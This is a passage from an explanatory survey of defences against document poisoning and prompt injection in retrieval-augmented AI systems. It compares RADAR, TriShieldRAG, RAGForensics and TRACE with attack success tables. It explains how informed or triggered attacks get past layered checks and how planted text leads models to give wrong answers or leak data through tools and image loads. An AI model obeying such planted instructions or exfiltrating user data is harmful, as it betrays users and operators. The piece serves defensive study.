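Σ [yᵢFᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)Sᵢ] + Σ Mᵢⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is 1 if the system keeps passage i and 0 if it discards it. Fᵢ is large when the passage conflicts with well-supported ones, and Sᵢ is large when other passages support it and the retriever ranked it highly. Mᵢⱼ measures the agreement between two passages, so keeping one and discarding the other adds a large penalty when they agree. Solving the problem exactly takes a fraction of a second.

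The use of rank in Sᵢ could favour a triggered attack, because a good trigger puts the planted document first. With ten passages, the first has about two and a half times the weight of the last.

| Planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10, ranked first | 74% | 7% | 11% |
| 2 of 10, ranked first and second | 82% | 28% | 30% |
| 1 of 50, ranked first | 65% | 9% | 5% |
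| 3 of 50, ranked first to third | 86% | 25% | 30% |

*Success of planted instructions on RealTimeQA, a set of news questions, with DeepSeek as the generator.*

RADAR was 2 to 16 points more accurate than RobustRAG in all four cases. But three poisoned passages out of 50, far short of a majority, still succeeded 30 percent of the time.

In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, only one passage in the search results contained an answer to a question about a football tournament, so poisoning the first result was enough for the attack to succeed. The defence's vote counts only passages that address the question, and there may be very few of them even when the system retrieves 50. An attacker who picks an obscure trigger would therefore have few other passages to outvote.

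The RADAR paper also tested an attack designed to confuse the judgement of whether two answers conflict, and this attack's success rate was at most three points higher than the ordinary attack's. The defence's main drawback is that it is slow, taking 21 seconds per question with ten passages and 87 with 50, compared with 2 for an undefended system.

### Three layers with one blind spot

If no single check is good enough, several can be combined. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) puts one check at each of the first three stages. The first screens documents on admission, the second re-ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three language models made by different companies.

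The combination cut attack success on Natural Questions from 79 to 1 percent against the original PoisonedRAG documents. The researchers then assumed an attacker who had read their specification and changed only the formatting of the documents. All 500 of these documents passed the admission check. Attack success was 62 percent with the full defence and 56 percent with no defence. On HotpotQA, it was 85 percent with the full defence and 86 percent without it.

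The arithmetic of layers explains the collapse. The chance that a poisoned document gets past all three is

P(passes 1) × P(passes 2, given 1) × P(passes 3, given 1 and 2).

If each of three layers misses one document in ten and the misses are independent, only one in 1,000 gets through. In TriShieldRAG, the second and third layers both judge the same retrieved passages, so passages that mislead one are likely to mislead the other. When the context was uniformly poisoned, the three models agreed at a rate of 0.96 and the attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that independence comes from reading passages in isolation, as RobustRAG does, not from using models from different companies.

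In theory, the later layers could tolerate poison in up to half of the retrieved passages, but the measured limit on Natural Questions was 21 percent. The attack succeeded 13 percent of the time with one passage in five poisoned and 42 percent of the time with two in five. The limit was 25 or 56 percent for other collections, so a company would have to measure the limit for its own collection.

Mohanty and colleagues did not test triggered attacks, but they expect BadRAG and TrojanRAG to reach the later layers as easily as their informed attacker did. The admission check mostly worked by detecting documents that repeat the target question word for word, and a triggered document has no single target question to repeat.

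### Finding the document afterwards

Once a user reports a wrong answer, the defender knows a query that activates the attack, which clean testing does not provide. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this query in a system called RAGForensics. The system retrieves the top five passages for the query and asks a language model whether each one promotes the wrong answer. It removes those that do and retrieves again until it has found five harmless passages.

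Across three attacks and three datasets, the system classified at least 97.4 percent of the examined passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 percent of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks by someone who knew the method, the worst miss rate rose only to 4.7 percent.

The tests covered only attacks on fixed questions. The method should also find triggered documents if the report includes the full query as the retriever received it, including any phrase added by a browser extension or prompt template. If the report includes only what the user remembers typing, the replayed query will lack the trigger and the method won't find the document.

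Two other limits matter more for triggered attacks. The search removes only the documents behind the reported query, so documents with other triggers remain. It also depends on someone reporting a problem, and a victim of EchoLeak would not have seen one.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system that does not need a complaint because it runs before the model answers. It uses the model's gradients to find the words in each passage that most influence the start of an answer, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several passages. This requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents its model through an API does not have.

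| | RAGForensics | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | After a reported error | Before each answer |
| Poison detected | At least 96.8% of poisoned passages | About 88% of poisoned retrievals |
| False alarms | At most 2.7% of harmless passages | About 13% of clean retrievals |
| Time per question | 5 to 17 seconds | 1 to 9 seconds |

*Detection rates come from each system's own tests, with TRACE in its balanced setting. The times come from the TRACE paper, which ran both systems on the same small models.*

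A false alarm rate of 13 percent is a serious problem for a defence that checks every query. If one query in 1,000 retrieves poisoned passages, then out of 10,000 queries TRACE would catch about nine of the ten attacks and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend the system only as a first screen. A stricter setting lowered false alarms to about 8 percent. The balanced setting flagged 39 percent of cases in which several harmless passages supported the same correct answer, but that test had only 17 sets of passages.

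TRACE is also a poor match for Phantom, because it relies on repetition across documents. Attacks that use a single document are outside its validated scope.

### Which tests included triggers

| Defence | Tested on triggered attacks? | Tested against an attacker who knows it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Yes | Yes, since AgentPoison optimises for fluency |
| Query rephrasing | Yes | Not in the tests described here |
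| RobustRAG | Yes, for refusals only | Not in the benchmark |
| InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG | Yes, for refusals only | Not in the benchmark |
| PRA-RAG | No, fixed questions | Not in its main experiments |
| RADAR | No, fixed questions | Yes, and it held up |
| TriShieldRAG | No, fixed questions | Yes, and it failed |
| RAGForensics | No, fixed questions | Yes, and it held up |
| TRACE | No, fixed questions | Not in its main experiments |

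Only the perplexity filter has a yes in both columns, and it failed. The guarantees behind RobustRAG and PRA-RAG partly make up for missing tests, because they apply to any attacker who stays below the limit, informed or not. An attacker whose trigger fills the top k with poisoned documents exceeds that limit.

### How often models obey what they retrieve

Generators differ in how often they follow a poisoned document that gets through. In RADAR's undefended runs, Chen and colleagues planted a single instruction in the first of ten passages, and DeepSeek gave the attacker's answer to 74 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. The rate was 79 to 89 percent for Grok-4-fast and 31 to 51 percent for GPT-4o.

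Zhang and colleagues compared ten models from early 2025 and found all substantially vulnerable, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant than the others. Newer models may resist attacks better than any of these. Only about one attack in five succeeded in the INFUSE tests described earlier, although the lower rate may be due to harder goals, such as stealing login keys, as well as better models.

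Defenders also need more than a model that resists instructions in documents. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely stored MemPoison's harmful recommendation but usually followed it once a separate memory system had stored it. The planted text was a statement of preference rather than an instruction, and a model that ignores instructions in documents must still use some of the information in them.

### Limiting what the model can do

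Tool permissions can contain the damage even if every earlier check fails. For a payload that needs a tool, the chain of success gets a third link:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(obeys, given retrieved) × P(system allows the action, given both).

In the example from the first section, the model would attempt the harmful action on 54 percent of triggered queries. If the system allows one in 20 of these attempts, the action succeeds on 2.7 percent of triggered queries. An assistant that only answers questions about travel rules does not need to send email, and removing that function reduces email theft to zero whatever the trigger is.

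A fixed permission rule also avoids the weakness in TriShieldRAG, whose later layers failed because they processed the poisoned passages. A rule that permits email only to company addresses doesn't process those passages, so their wording cannot change what it permits. The defender doesn't have to recognise the trigger, the document or the stolen data.

Rehberger's delayed attack on Gemini worked because the restriction on sensitive tools lasted only for the turn in which Gemini read the untrusted text. A restriction therefore has to last as long as the untrusted text can influence the model. For an agent with long-term memory, that could be weeks, so each stored memory would need a record of where it came from.

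The rule must also cover every way data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the data when it loaded an image, so the attack did not need an email function. Asking the user to approve each sensitive action can stop some of these leaks, but people who see such requests often may stop reading them.

Tool permissions do not stop payloads that need no tool. For example, the refusals and slanted answers induced by BadRAG, or a false return period for an Xbox, reach the user as ordinary text.
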